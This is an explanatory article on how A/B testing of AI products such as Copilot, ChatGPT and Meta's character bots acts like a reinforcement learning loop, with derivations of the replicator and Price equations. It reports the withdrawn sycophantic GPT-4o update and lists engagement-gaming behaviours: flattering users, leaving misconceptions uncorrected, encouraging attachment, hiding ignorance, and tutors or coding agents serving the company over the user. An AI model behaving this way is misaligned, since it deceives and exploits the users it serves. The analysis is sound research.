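# Product experiments on AI models as a reinforcement learning loop

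## How AI products are tested on users, and why this resembles reinforcement learning

Companies with chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products usually try a new version on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. The standard method is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares the average outcomes. If the new version does better on the company's chosen measures, it replaces the old one and becomes the baseline for the next test.

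Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Repeated product tests are similar, but whole models take the place of actions, and a measure such as how many users come back takes the place of the reward. If the similarity is close enough, AI products may drift towards whatever raises that measure, including behaviour that nobody at the company asked for.

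### One release cycle

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is one of the better documented cases. While a programmer types, Copilot suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts, dismisses or ignores it. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett et al., 2026) describes how a single model replaced the three behind these suggestions over two releases.

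A variant is one of the versions of a deployed system compared in an experiment. It includes more than the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At Copilot, a variant is a model plus the editor settings that determine when the editor calls the model and how it displays the answer. With the model unchanged, one settings change that kept ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22%. In a chatbot, the variant also includes the tools the model can use and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation.

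The proposal process is whatever produces new variants. For Copilot, this was mostly further training, which engineers redirected after each disappointing result. There were 208 runs of reinforcement learning across the two releases, plus 15 runs of training on example edits. AI systems have also begun to propose some variants. *A/B Agent* (2026) presents one that generates the strategies to test in industrial recommendation systems.

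This much training produces far more candidate models than a company can test on users, so the Copilot team first screened them offline, on recorded or constructed cases. The team took a copy of the model every 100 training steps and ran it on 19 cases drawn from earlier failures. Copies that did well went on to four larger benchmarks, and the best of those went to human testers inside the company. Only 24 candidates reached an A/B test.

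Developers test on users, even though offline screening is cheap, because offline scores are a poor guide to what users do. Gong and colleagues compared offline scores with user behavior for 20 candidates, and none of the correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each correlation drew on ten or fewer experiments per release, so they could easily have missed a real link, but they found no offline score reliable enough to replace the live test. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes it as common for an update to pass comprehensive offline benchmarks and then bring no gain in live experiments.

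For the live test, Microsoft drew a small random sample of users, split it equally between the candidate and the version then in production, and usually waited at least a week. The decision to release a candidate rests mainly on the launch metric, while a guardrail metric must not get worse by more than a set amount. In Copilot's first release, the team wanted suggestions to appear sooner and the model to produce less text for each one. Its guardrails included the numbers of accepted, dismissed and ignored suggestions, and the share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two different days. The fourteenth candidate cut the delay by 7% and the output by 59%, with no significant harm to the guardrail metrics. Microsoft shipped it, and it became part of the baseline that the next ten candidates had to match.

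Drawing on their work at the music service Spotify, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) state the decision more formally in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Let δ be the true effect of a change on a metric for which higher values are better. The core of their rule requires significant evidence that δ > 0 for at least one success metric and that δ > −ε for every guardrail metric, where ε is the loss the company will tolerate. In their example, a change meant to increase the minutes of music people play must not reduce the minutes of podcasts they play by too much.

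Spotify's guardrails require evidence that any harm is small, whereas Microsoft's check requires only that the experiment find no statistically significant harm. A harmful change can therefore pass Microsoft's check if the data are too noisy to reveal the harm. Gong and colleagues were aware of this problem, and they held candidates back when the results were too uncertain or when internal testers found faults that the metrics had missed.

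ChatGPT goes through much the same stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists offline evaluations, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and then an A/B test with a small number of users. The A/B test measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. People then decide whether to launch.

The longest public run of such cycles comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for seven days each, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. It judged launches by engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth rises when users are active in more of the test week, and depth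 is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions raised engagement. The eighth, V12, left breadth flat and lowered depth by 2.9%. Meta still lists V12 among the deployed versions, so a version apparently didn't have to improve these metrics to be deployed.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a chatbot has answered a question and can either stop or add a follow-up question. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or response in each situation. Here, the policy gives each ending a probability of one half. The ending it produces is the action, and the reward is 1 if the user writes back and 0 otherwise. We don't learn whether the user would have written back after the other ending. This is a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option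 picked. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits.

Suppose users write back 60% of the time after a follow-up question and 40% after a plain stop, for an average reward of 0.5. A policy gradient method makes actions more likely in proportion to how much better than average their reward was. The follow-up question earns 0.1 more than the average and the plain stop 0.1 less, so the method gradually shifts probability from stopping to asking until the chatbot almost always asks. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm, works from single trials. For each sampled action, it computes the gradient of the action's log-probability, which is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and multiplies it by the reward. The calculation does not include whether the follow-up question helped the user.

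AI companies train their models with more complex versions of this procedure. That training, which changes a model's weights before or between releases, is the inner loop. The outer loop is the cycle of proposing variants, testing them on users and releasing one, which becomes the next baseline.

The same example applies when a company chooses between two finished chatbots, one that tends to ask follow-up questions and one that does not. The company serves each to a tenth of its users, finds that more people return to the one that asks questions, and releases it. The product now asks more questions than before, even though this step involved no gradient updates to any weights. A deployed chatbot is a policy over responses, and the company's division of traffic acts as a second policy whose actions are chatbots.

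| In reinforcement learning | In product experiments | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Variant that a user gets | Close |
| Reward known only for the action taken | Each user gets one variant | Close |
| Probability of an action | Share of traffic that goes to a variant | Doubtful: people set it, in a few large jumps |
| Situation in which the policy acts | The user and the request | Doubtful: random assignment ignores both |
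| Reward | Launch metric | Doubtful: guardrails and staff judgement also count |
| Update of the policy | Release of the winner as the next baseline | Doubtful: one switch in place of many small steps |
| List of available actions | Output of the proposal process | Doubtful: the list is new in every round |

The number of interactions that a single decision covers also differs. *Model Selection for Production System via Automated Online Experiments* (2021) describes a method for picking among production models by deploying them in turn. It contrasts this method with bandit algorithms, which make a new choice for each interaction, whereas a choice between whole models covers many interactions at once.

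Nie and colleagues use similar language for their own work at Meta, which they describe as climbing a landscape whose height is engagement. At each step, they collect data around the model's current position, estimate which direction is up, and move the model that way.

### Where the comparison comes from

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea of two loops, one inside the other, to companies, bodies and brains as well as AI. The outer loop is slow and wasteful but runs on real outcomes, such as bankruptcy or death, while the inner loop learns quickly and efficiently but may learn the wrong thing. A firm whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt gets one bit of information to spread over billions of decisions, which isn't enough to show what went wrong. The outer loop can still remove the inner learners that went wrong.

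Branwen arranges learning methods by how much of the path from model to result they use. Evolution uses almost none of it, since it just tries many models and keeps those with the best outcomes. REINFORCE uses a little more. In an example the essay borrows from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a program plays 100 games of Pong at 200 moves each and wins 12. Training then encourages all 2,400 moves from the games it won and discourages all 17,600 from the games it lost, whether or not each move was good.

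The two levels can also work together, as they did when DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. During a match, each agent learned from points for flags and attacks, which are plentiful but only loosely tied to winning. Between matches, a second process adjusted how much each kind of point counted by replacing agents that lost, even those with many points, with altered copies of agents that won.

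In Branwen's scheme, the outer process disciplines the inner one only if nobody can fake the outer signal. A week of engagement figures from an A/B test does not meet that standard, so training and A/B testing do not map directly onto the inner and outer processes. The essay gives the number of daily users as an example of a company's internal measure, which must eventually be borne out by profits. A launch metric is likewise a proxy, though closer to users than a benchmark is, and it can either correct the inner loop's mistakes or reinforce them.

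The AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka applied the comparison to chatbots in 2025. He started from that April's GPT-4o update, which had done well in its A/B test but which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model flattered its users. He considered REINFORCE with rewards of only 0 or 1. Only responses that earn a 1 change the weights, so a training step amounts to "keep this change if it helps, otherwise do nothing". A release gate applies the same rule to a whole update, whatever its source. Paleka noted that if the updates were random mutations, this would be evolution. He presented the parallel with reinforcement learning as a loose one. It is loose because REINFORCE computes the direction of the change from the rewarded action, while a gate only accepts or rejects a change that somebody has already made.

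Paleka expected retention to become the dominant metric, because losing a user to a competitor is easy to measure and affects earnings, while the helpfulness of an answer is hard to measure and only loosely tied to earnings. He took OpenAI's purchase of the A/B testing company Statsig in September 2025 as a hint that such tests would become more important.

The public evidence on ChatGPT mostly supports him. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said in a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), that there was no single thing to optimise for. Moments later, asked to divide 100 points among his metrics, he said of long-term retention that he "would put all my points there". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive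 to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, says daily and weekly return rates became the key success metrics under Turley. Copilot is a weaker case, since returning users appear only as a guardrail metric.

Real improvements in helpfulness also bring users back, but they are hard to make. Paleka listed some cheaper ways for an update to pass the gate:

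- agreeing with users and leaving their misconceptions alone;
- adding follow-up questions after the model has already answered the request;
- admitting ignorance less often, so that users do not go and try another model;
- tolerating or encouraging one-sided emotional attachment to the model;
- recommending a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free.

He also had a more speculative worry, that selecting for retention might change behaviour that no retention metric covers. Researchers have found that training a model towards one narrow bad behaviour can bring out others. For example, a coding agent might favour its own maker's models when it builds software for a customer, or a tutor might teach less per session so that the student has to return. He wanted evaluations that measure such tendencies directly.

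Paleka also conceded that the effect is small. Accepting or rejecting a proposed update gives one bit of information, and he did not expect A/B tests to have shaped model behaviour much by then. Copilot's 24 candidates gave at most 24 bits over two releases, while the training behind the final model ran for 3,280 steps of reinforcement learning, each with fresh graded responses. Even if all 92 changes that Paleka counted in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025 had been tested, they would have given at most 92 bits. The people who read the results do learn more than a yes or a no. When an early Copilot test showed fewer accepted suggestions, the team aimed its next round of training at that weakness.

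### Two channels from users to models

User behaviour can affect a model in two ways, which discussions of the subject often conflate. A company can use it to choose among finished variants, as in the cases above. It can also train a model on data from deployment, such as conversations, ratings, and signs that a user continued or gave up. *Model Optimization Flywheel*, by McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun, reports that Shopify does this with the traffic from its experiments. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards for the GPT-4o update before A/B testing the update.

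Training on such data can use feedback on each response to adjust the weights that produced it. Where the company turns the data into a reward, this is literally reinforcement learning. Choosing among variants with A/B tests evaluates all the changes between two versions together. Meta uses both methods, so it is impossible to tell from its rising engagement figures how much each contributed. Meta also says that not all of the cumulative growth came from the models. A chatbot's engagement-seeking behavior is therefore weak evidence that A/B tests caused it, unless one can rule out the training data.

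The analogy is in question only for the choice among finished variants. To be useful, calling that choice reinforcement learning would have to predict more than the plain description, "companies test their products", which already implies that versions that test well will survive. It might predict, for instance, that small behaviours nobody deliberately proposed will accumulate over many releases because each raises the metric a little, or that we can calculate the speed of this drift from the number of tests and the noise in them. The reinforcement learning description could also mislead by suggesting that a learner pursues a single reward, when in fact people meet and weigh a dozen metrics.

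## The mathematics: shifting traffic between variants as a policy gradient

Suppose a company has three finished chatbots and can send any share of its users to each. The chatbots and their average rewards stay fixed, so the company can adjust only the traffic. In this setting, moving users towards the better chatbots can be a policy gradient method in the strict sense, and the proof takes a page of algebra. Real release cycles break most of these assumptions, so it matters which assumptions each result needs.

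Let wᵢ be the share of traffic that goes to variant i, and rᵢ the average reward from a user who gets it, for instance the fraction of such users who return the next day. The average reward over all users is

r̄ = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ

where Σᵢ means a sum over all variants. When a user arrives, the system picks variant i with probability wᵢ.

### The gradient of the average reward

A gradient method needs numbers that it can move freely, and shares are not free, because they must be positive and add up to one. The usual remedy is to give each variant a score θᵢ, its logit, which can be any number at all. The softmax function then turns logits into shares:

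wᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Raising one logit raises that variant's share at the expense of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing.

When θᵢ rises slightly, variant i gains share at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ), and every other variant j loses share at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Multiplying each of these changes by the reward of the variant concerned and adding them up gives the effect on the average reward:

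∂r̄/∂θᵢ = wᵢrᵢ − wᵢ Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

So gradient ascent raises the logit of any variant that beats the current average and lowers the logit of any that falls below it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for a mixture of fixed behaviours inside one language model, to explain how training on one kind of task can ruin performance on another. The algebra is the same for whole models that share a product's traffic.

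REINFORCE reaches the same formula from single users. If a user gets variant k and yields reward R, the gradient of log wₖ with respect to θᵢ is 1 − wᵢ when i is the variant the user got, and −wᵢ when it is not. REINFORCE multiplies this by R. Averaged over the variants that a user might get, the result is

wᵢrᵢ(1 − wᵢ) − Σₖ≠ᵢ wₖrₖwᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A system that adjusted its traffic split in this way after every user would be running REINFORCE, with chatbots as the actions.

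Because of the factor wᵢ in front, a good variant with little traffic grows very slowly. Take two variants, with x the share of the better one and d its lead in reward. Under the plain gradient, x grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x)²d. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) find the same factor for agents that learn whether to cooperate. At x = 0.01, the rate is only about 0.0002d, so growth is very slow even when the lead is large.

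### The natural gradient and the replicator equation

The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient ascent treats a change of 0.1 in any logit as the same distance, although changing one logit may redirect a large share of users and changing another only a handful. The natural gradient measures distance by how much the probabilities change. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small changes in the logits alter the distribution. For softmax shares, F has wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) on the diagonal and −wᵢwⱼ everywhere else.

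In this problem almost everything cancels. Multiplying F by the list of rewards r gives wᵢrᵢ − wᵢ Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ in row i, which is the ordinary gradient again. The ordinary gradient is therefore Fr, and undoing F leaves r. (Strictly, F has no inverse, since adding a constant to all logits has no effect, but that constant drops out of the shares.) Each logit simply rises at a rate equal to its variant's reward, dθᵢ/dt = rᵢ. The shares then move as

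dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ(dθᵢ/dt − Σⱼ wⱼ dθⱼ/dt) = wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use for a population whose types reproduce at different rates. Each type's percentage growth rate equals its fitness minus the average fitness. Natural selection among fixed types and natural gradient ascent on a traffic split follow the same differential equation.

The right-hand side looks the same as the ordinary gradient found earlier, which often causes confusion, but it now gives the rate of change of a variant's share rather than its logit. In the two-variant case, the better variant's share grows at a rate of x(1 − x)d. It takes about 4.6/d units of time to climb from 1% of traffic to 50%, compared with 54/d under the ordinary gradient, which is nearly twelve times as long.

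In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show how this slowness hurts a learner when rewards change. Their learner wins a round by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent, which shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the learner's shortfall against the best single action in hindsight. A discrete version of the replicator equation had nearly constant regret however long the game lasted. With the plain softmax gradient, regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with a step size tuned for each game length. When they added an action that always loses, the plain gradient's regret grew in direct proportion to the number of rounds. By the time tails became the right answer, the plain gradient had made tails so improbable that the new rewards had little effect.

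The two methods also treat ties differently. If two variants tie for the highest reward, the replicator equation preserves the ratio between their traffic shares. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the plain gradient, the larger share keeps growing relative to the smaller, though neither variant is better.

### Exponential weights, and an example with three variants

Nobody can move traffic continuously. A discrete step of size η adds ηrᵢ to each logit, and putting the new logits through the softmax gives

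wᵢ ← wᵢ·exp(ηrᵢ)/Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new shares add up to one. This update goes by the names of exponential weights and Hedge. It is also how natural policy gradient works in full reinforcement learning problems with softmax policies: *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same formula, with the expected total reward after an action in place of rᵢ and a separate set of probabilities for each situation. A company that assigns users at random has only one set.

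Let three variants start with equal shares and take a step of η = 10.

| Variant | Mean reward | Share before | exp(10r), relative to A | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.247 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.302 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.333 | 1.822 | 0.451 |

The average reward rises from 0.5267 to 0.5331, a gain of 0.0064. The replicator equation predicts nearly the same number. Multiplying each share's growth by its reward and adding up gives the speed at which the average improves:

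dr̄/dt = Σᵢ rᵢwᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ² − r̄²

The right-hand side is the variance of reward across the traffic, which here is 0.000622. Ten times that is 0.0062. The small gap arises because the shares change during the step, which changes the variance.

An ordinary gradient step of the same size would have moved the shares only to 0.304, 0.325 and 0.371, for a gain of 0.0021. Exponential-weights steps add in the exponent, so ten steps of size 10 have the same effect as one of size 100, leaving C with 98.0% of the traffic, B with 1.8% and A with 0.2%.

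### Learning from one user at a time

The calculation so far takes the mean rewards as known. A company sees only individual users, who come back or don't. The economist John G. Cross proposed a simple rule for learning from such single outcomes. Suppose a user gets variant k and yields a reward u between 0 and 1. The rule moves the share of k a fraction αu of the way towards 1 and shrinks every other share by the same fraction:

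wₖ ← wₖ + αu(1 − wₖ), and wⱼ ← wⱼ − αuwⱼ for every other j

Under Cross's rule with α = 0.01, one returning user raises a variant's share from 0.333 to 0.340. If the user doesn't return, the shares stay the same. The expected change in wᵢ comes from the same sum as in REINFORCE and equals αwᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), a small step along the replicator equation. Cross's rule moves the probabilities directly, while REINFORCE moves the logits.

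A correct average does not determine where any single run will go. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved a limit theorem that covers single runs. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) states it in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, if α shrinks towards zero and time is sped up by 1/α to compensate, the random path of the probabilities converges to the solution of the replicator equation over any fixed, finite stretch of time. When α is small, any visible movement takes many users, and their individual luck averages out. The abstract of Börgers and Sarin's working paper of the same title cautions that, in the version of the model studied there, the learning process has the replicator limit only under certain conditions. Outside them, the process is also affected by "probability matching", the habit of choosing options in proportion to how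 often they succeed.

The limit to a finite stretch of time matters because the long-run outcomes can differ. The replicator equation always ends with the best variant, provided that variant starts with some traffic, but the random process can settle on a worse one. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, points out that the learner in Börgers and Sarin's model is certain to settle on a single action eventually, and that with positive probability the action is a poor one. In the extreme case of α = 1, with rewards of 0 or 1, the first user to come back sends all traffic permanently to the variant they saw. In the three-variant example, C would win 35% of the time and A, the worst, 32%. A smaller α makes settling on a worse variant less likely but still possible. Ianni also cites a proof by Aldo Rustichini that a single learner of this type whose steps shrink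 as experience accumulates almost surely ends up with the best action, if there is a unique one.

The replicator equation also arises where no individual learns. In *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024) consider a population in which each member picks another at random and copies its choice with a probability equal to the other's reward. In an infinite population, the shares of the choices follow the replicator equation, so the population makes the expected update of one learner that uses Cross's rule. They prove a similar result for a simplified model of honey bees looking for a nest, where scouts spend longer advertising sites that seem better and the other bees follow the first advertisement they meet.

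This supports one part of the analogy with product tests, that a policy gradient can take place without anyone computing or intending one. In simulations with ten possible nest sites, 500 scouts were enough to follow the theory closely and find the best site, but much smaller swarms often settled on an inferior one. In a small population, a choice can die out by chance, and pure imitation cannot bring it back.

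### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks shares, but people who worry about product tests mostly care about behaviour, such as how often the deployed system asks a follow-up question. An equation due to the geneticist George Price covers any such trait. Let zᵢ be the trait's value in variant i, and let gᵢ be the factor by which that variant's share grows in one round, so that the new share is wᵢ′ = wᵢgᵢ. The average of g, weighted by the old shares, is 1. The variants themselves may change between rounds too, for example through further training, from zᵢ to zᵢ′. The change in the average trait is

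Δz̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

Adding and subtracting Σᵢ wᵢ′zᵢ splits it in two:

Δz̄ = Σᵢ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ)zᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Since wᵢ′ − wᵢ = wᵢ(gᵢ − 1) and g averages 1, the first sum is the covariance between growth and the trait:

Δz̄ = Cov(g, z) + Σᵢ wᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

The covariance is the selection term, the part of the change that comes from moving traffic between unchanged variants. The other sum is the transmission term, the part that comes from changes to the variants.

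Suppose A, B and C end 20%, 50% and 40% of their answers with a follow-up question. The average is 36.7% at equal shares and 38.1% after the step of size 10. Selection has therefore added 1.4 points, even though the reward did not include questions and the variant with the most questions did not win. If engineers then retrain all three variants to lower their rates by 3 points, the transmission term is −3 and the average finishes 1.6 points below its starting value.

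*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation in this way for a simulated policy with a finite list of prompts and actions. Each prompt-action pair has a fixed trait score, so the transmission term is zero. At each training step, the change in the average trait equals the covariance up to rounding, and adding up the covariances reproduces the average trait's path through training.

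Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930, follows if the trait is fitness itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives the derivation for separate generations. If each type multiplies by its fitness fᵢ, its share grows by gᵢ = fᵢ/f̄. Without mutation the transmission term vanishes, and what remains is

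Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall, and it stops rising only when all the surviving types are equally fit. The honey-bee model works this way, with a site's quality as its fitness. The same rule would give the three chatbots shares of 0.316, 0.329 and 0.354 after one round, and a gain of 0.000622/0.5267, or about 0.0012. Exponential weights with η = 10 favor the better chatbots more strongly, so the gain there was five times as large. When offspring can differ from their parents, this guarantee no longer holds, and Harris shows that average fitness can even decline towards zero.

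### One equation for learning and selection

If selection among variants obeys the Price equation, and learning algorithms do too, one might conclude that a company's release cycle is a learning algorithm. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, provides the broadest basis for such a claim. He starts from the selection term and fits a straight line to growth as a function of the trait. If f is the slope of that line, the covariance equals f times the variance of the trait. A population therefore moves further when the trait matters more for success, and also when the population varies more in it. With many traits, the variance becomes a matrix M. Adding the transmission term b and random noise ξ gives

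Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ̄ now stands for the average of whatever parameters are changing.

Frank then fits known methods into this form by choosing M, b and ξ. In natural selection, M is the covariance of traits in the population. In Newton's method, a classic optimisation procedure, M is the inverse of the curvature of the function being optimised. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, uses M to rescale each parameter and b to add momentum from earlier steps. Bayesian updating also fits because it multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its relative likelihood, just as selection multiplies each share by its relative growth. The form even covers a neural network in training, which has one set of weights and no population, because the slope of the fitted line approaches an ordinary gradient as a population narrows around its average.

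Frank shows that the variance in growth in Fisher's theorem equals Σᵢ (Δwᵢ)²/wᵢ. This sum is the squared length of the step, measured using the Fisher information, as in the natural gradient. For the three chatbots, it is 0.066.

The unification shows less than it seems to about whether product experiments learn. As Frank acknowledges, the equation defines growth as the ratio of new share to old share, so it holds by definition for any change. It would hold even if a manager set each week's traffic by rolling dice. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes the split as "an accounting correspondence, not an independent evolution law". The predictions come from the further claim that companies shift traffic so that growth depends on reward in a particular way, for example gᵢ = exp(ηrᵢ)/Z.

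The Price equation is still useful as a way to account for changes in a trait. A company could use its two terms to separate the effect of retraining its models from the effect of selecting among them, if it measured the trait in every variant before and after each change.

### Releasing the winner to everyone

The usual launch, which gives the winner of a test to everyone, is an exponential weights update with an infinitely large step. A step of size η multiplies a losing variant's share relative to the winner's by exp(−ηd), where d is the gap in reward, and this factor goes to zero as η grows. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) describes natural policy gradient as soft policy iteration. Ordinary policy iteration switches entirely to the action that looks best, as a launch does.

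When rewards are known and unchanging, the hard switch is the right decision, because sending everyone to C raises the average reward by 0.0333 at once, five times the gain from the step of size 10. After the switch, all users have the same variant, so the variance of reward is zero and so is the selection term for every trait. Exponential weights cannot restart selection, since any multiple of a zero share is zero. If B became the better variant a month later, a split that still gave it 2% of the traffic would shift back towards it, but a product that served only C would collect no evidence that B was now better.

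Unlike a population of bees, a company can store retired models and bring them back, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But someone has to decide to restore a model, and the variety for the next test normally comes from new candidates.

Hard switching also changes how fast the product improves. With small steps, the gain is the step size times the variance, so doubling all the gaps between variants quadruples the gain. When all traffic moves to the winner, the gain is the winner's reward minus the average, so doubling the gaps only doubles it. For a product with ordinary launches, Fisher's variance formula would therefore give the wrong speed of drift, and the calculation should start from the gap between winner and baseline.

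### What the proofs require

When the set of variants is fixed and their mean rewards are fixed and known, the replicator equation and exponential weights never lower the average reward, as long as every variant starts with some traffic. Both concentrate all traffic on the best variant, or on several if they tie. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, following the plain gradient continuously also concentrates traffic on the best variants. When the rewards are noisy and come from single users, Börgers and Sarin's theorem covers small steps over a limited time. It does not cover a few launches that each move all the traffic based on one week's estimates.

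The replicator equation holds without the assumption of fixed rewards, but the average reward is then no longer guaranteed to improve. Garrido-Merchán gives the textbook example of a game in which animals compete for food as hawks, which fight, or doves, which share. In a population of doves, each animal earns 1. A rare hawk earns 2, so hawks spread until the population settles at half hawks and half doves, with everyone earning 0.5. The average falls by half even though the equation always favours the type that is earning more than average. Something similar could happen to a product if one variant's success changed what users expect from the others.

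Garrido-Merchán's monograph also distinguishes three ways in which two models can correspond. They can be identical by definition, equivalent by a theorem that preserves the solutions, or similar only in form, with a match that depends on assumptions the general case violates. Gradual reallocation of traffic among fixed chatbots with known rewards falls in the second category. The release cycle of a real product so far falls only in the third, because its list of variants changes every round, its rewards are estimates, and people can overrule the result.

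Even with better data, this analysis would only show which existing chatbots should get more users, because every gradient in it is taken with respect to traffic. It would not show how to change a chatbot's weights to get a better one, which remains the job of the proposal process.

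## Where new variants come from: random change, evolution strategies and deliberate design

The crudest way to propose a new variant is to add a small random number to every weight of the current model. The company tests the result, keeps it if the metric rises, and otherwise returns to the previous model. On average, the changes it keeps follow the gradient of the metric, even though the company never computes it.

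### Keeping the random changes that help

Let θ be the list of the model's weights, R(θ) the metric and g its gradient, whose length |g| is the slope in the steepest direction. The random change δ adds an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight. If σ is small, the metric changes by about |g|s, where s is the distance δ moves the weights along the gradient. This distance is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

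If the company can measure the metric exactly, it keeps the change whenever s is positive. Movement in all other directions is unrelated to s, so it averages out to zero. Along the gradient, counting every rejected change as a step of zero, the average is

∫₀^∞ s · exp(−s²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) ds = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The average step is therefore σ/√(2π) times the unit gradient g/|g|. Its length doesn't depend on the slope |g|, because the test uses only the sign of the change. A metric that barely responds to the weights produces steps as long, on average, as one that responds strongly.

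Real tests have measurement error. Suppose the error in the measured difference is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, and the company keeps any change that appears to help. A change then passes with probability Φ(|g|s/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Weighting s by this probability gives

average step = σ²g / √(2π(σ²|g|² + τ²))

With τ = 0, the average step is the same as in the earlier result. When the noise is much larger than the typical true effect σ|g|, the average step becomes σ²g/(τ√(2π)), which is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient ascent. Noise ten times the size of the typical effect shortens the average step to about a tenth of its length without noise.

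*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a closely related equivalence for neuroevolution, which trains neural networks by mutation and selection. The version it studied minimises a loss, the network's error. It always keeps a mutation that lowers the loss and keeps a harmful one with probability exp(−βΔU), where ΔU is the increase in loss and β sets how strict the rule is. When β is infinite, the rule rejects every harmful mutation and the average step is σ/√(2π) along the unit gradient, as above, while a finite β gives an average step of βσ²/2 times the gradient. A lenient rule therefore acts much like a noisy measurement, except that noise also makes a company reject some real improvements.

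The equivalence is with noisy gradient descent, so each run follows the gradient plus random jitter, and only the average over many independent runs traces the smooth path. Whitelam and colleagues confirmed this on a network with 90 weights, averaging 1,000 runs, and on one with 7,489 weights, averaging 100. A company gets only one run, and in the simulations with finite β, single runs looked little like the gradient path.

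The proof also requires small mutations, because it assumes that the loss changes linearly over each mutation. With larger mutations the process can still learn, but it no longer follows the gradient, and with very large ones it learns too slowly to be useful. It is hard to know in advance how small the mutations must be, so Whitelam and colleagues suggest trying several values of σ and checking that the results agree once time is rescaled.

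### Why blind search fails with billions of weights

The small-mutation condition becomes very strict in a large model. Suppose the metric has a single peak and curves downwards equally in all N directions, so that moving a distance x from the peak in any direction lowers the metric by ½kx². A random change gains or loses about σ|g| along the gradient, and loses about ½kNσ² because it also moves in every other direction. The loss grows with N but the gain does not, so σ must shrink in proportion to 1/N for the change to have a reasonable chance of passing. At that size, even a successful change barely improves the metric.

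At the best choice of σ, the size of the random changes, about 27% of changes pass, and each proposal closes on average 0.4/N of the remaining gap to the peak, where N is the number of weights. Halving the gap takes about 1.7N proposals. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 12 billion tests, each with exact measurement. By comparison, GitHub Copilot's two releases had 24 candidates in A/B tests. One gradient step of the right length would reach the peak.

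In real models, curvature varies by direction. If most directions are nearly flat, random movement along them does little harm, and only the much smaller number of steep directions matters. How much this helps has to be tested, and for years the usual view was pessimistic.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy also tries random changes, but it uses all the scores. From the current weights θ, it makes a population of altered copies θ + σε, where each ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. It scores every copy and estimates the gradient as

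E[R(θ + σε)ε]/σ

where E means the average over copies. Take one weight and σ = 0.1. If ε = 1 scores 0.62 and ε = −1 scores 0.58, the estimate is (0.62 − 0.58)/2 divided by 0.1, or 0.2, which is the slope between the two points. The weights then move a small way in the estimated direction, and the next round starts from there.

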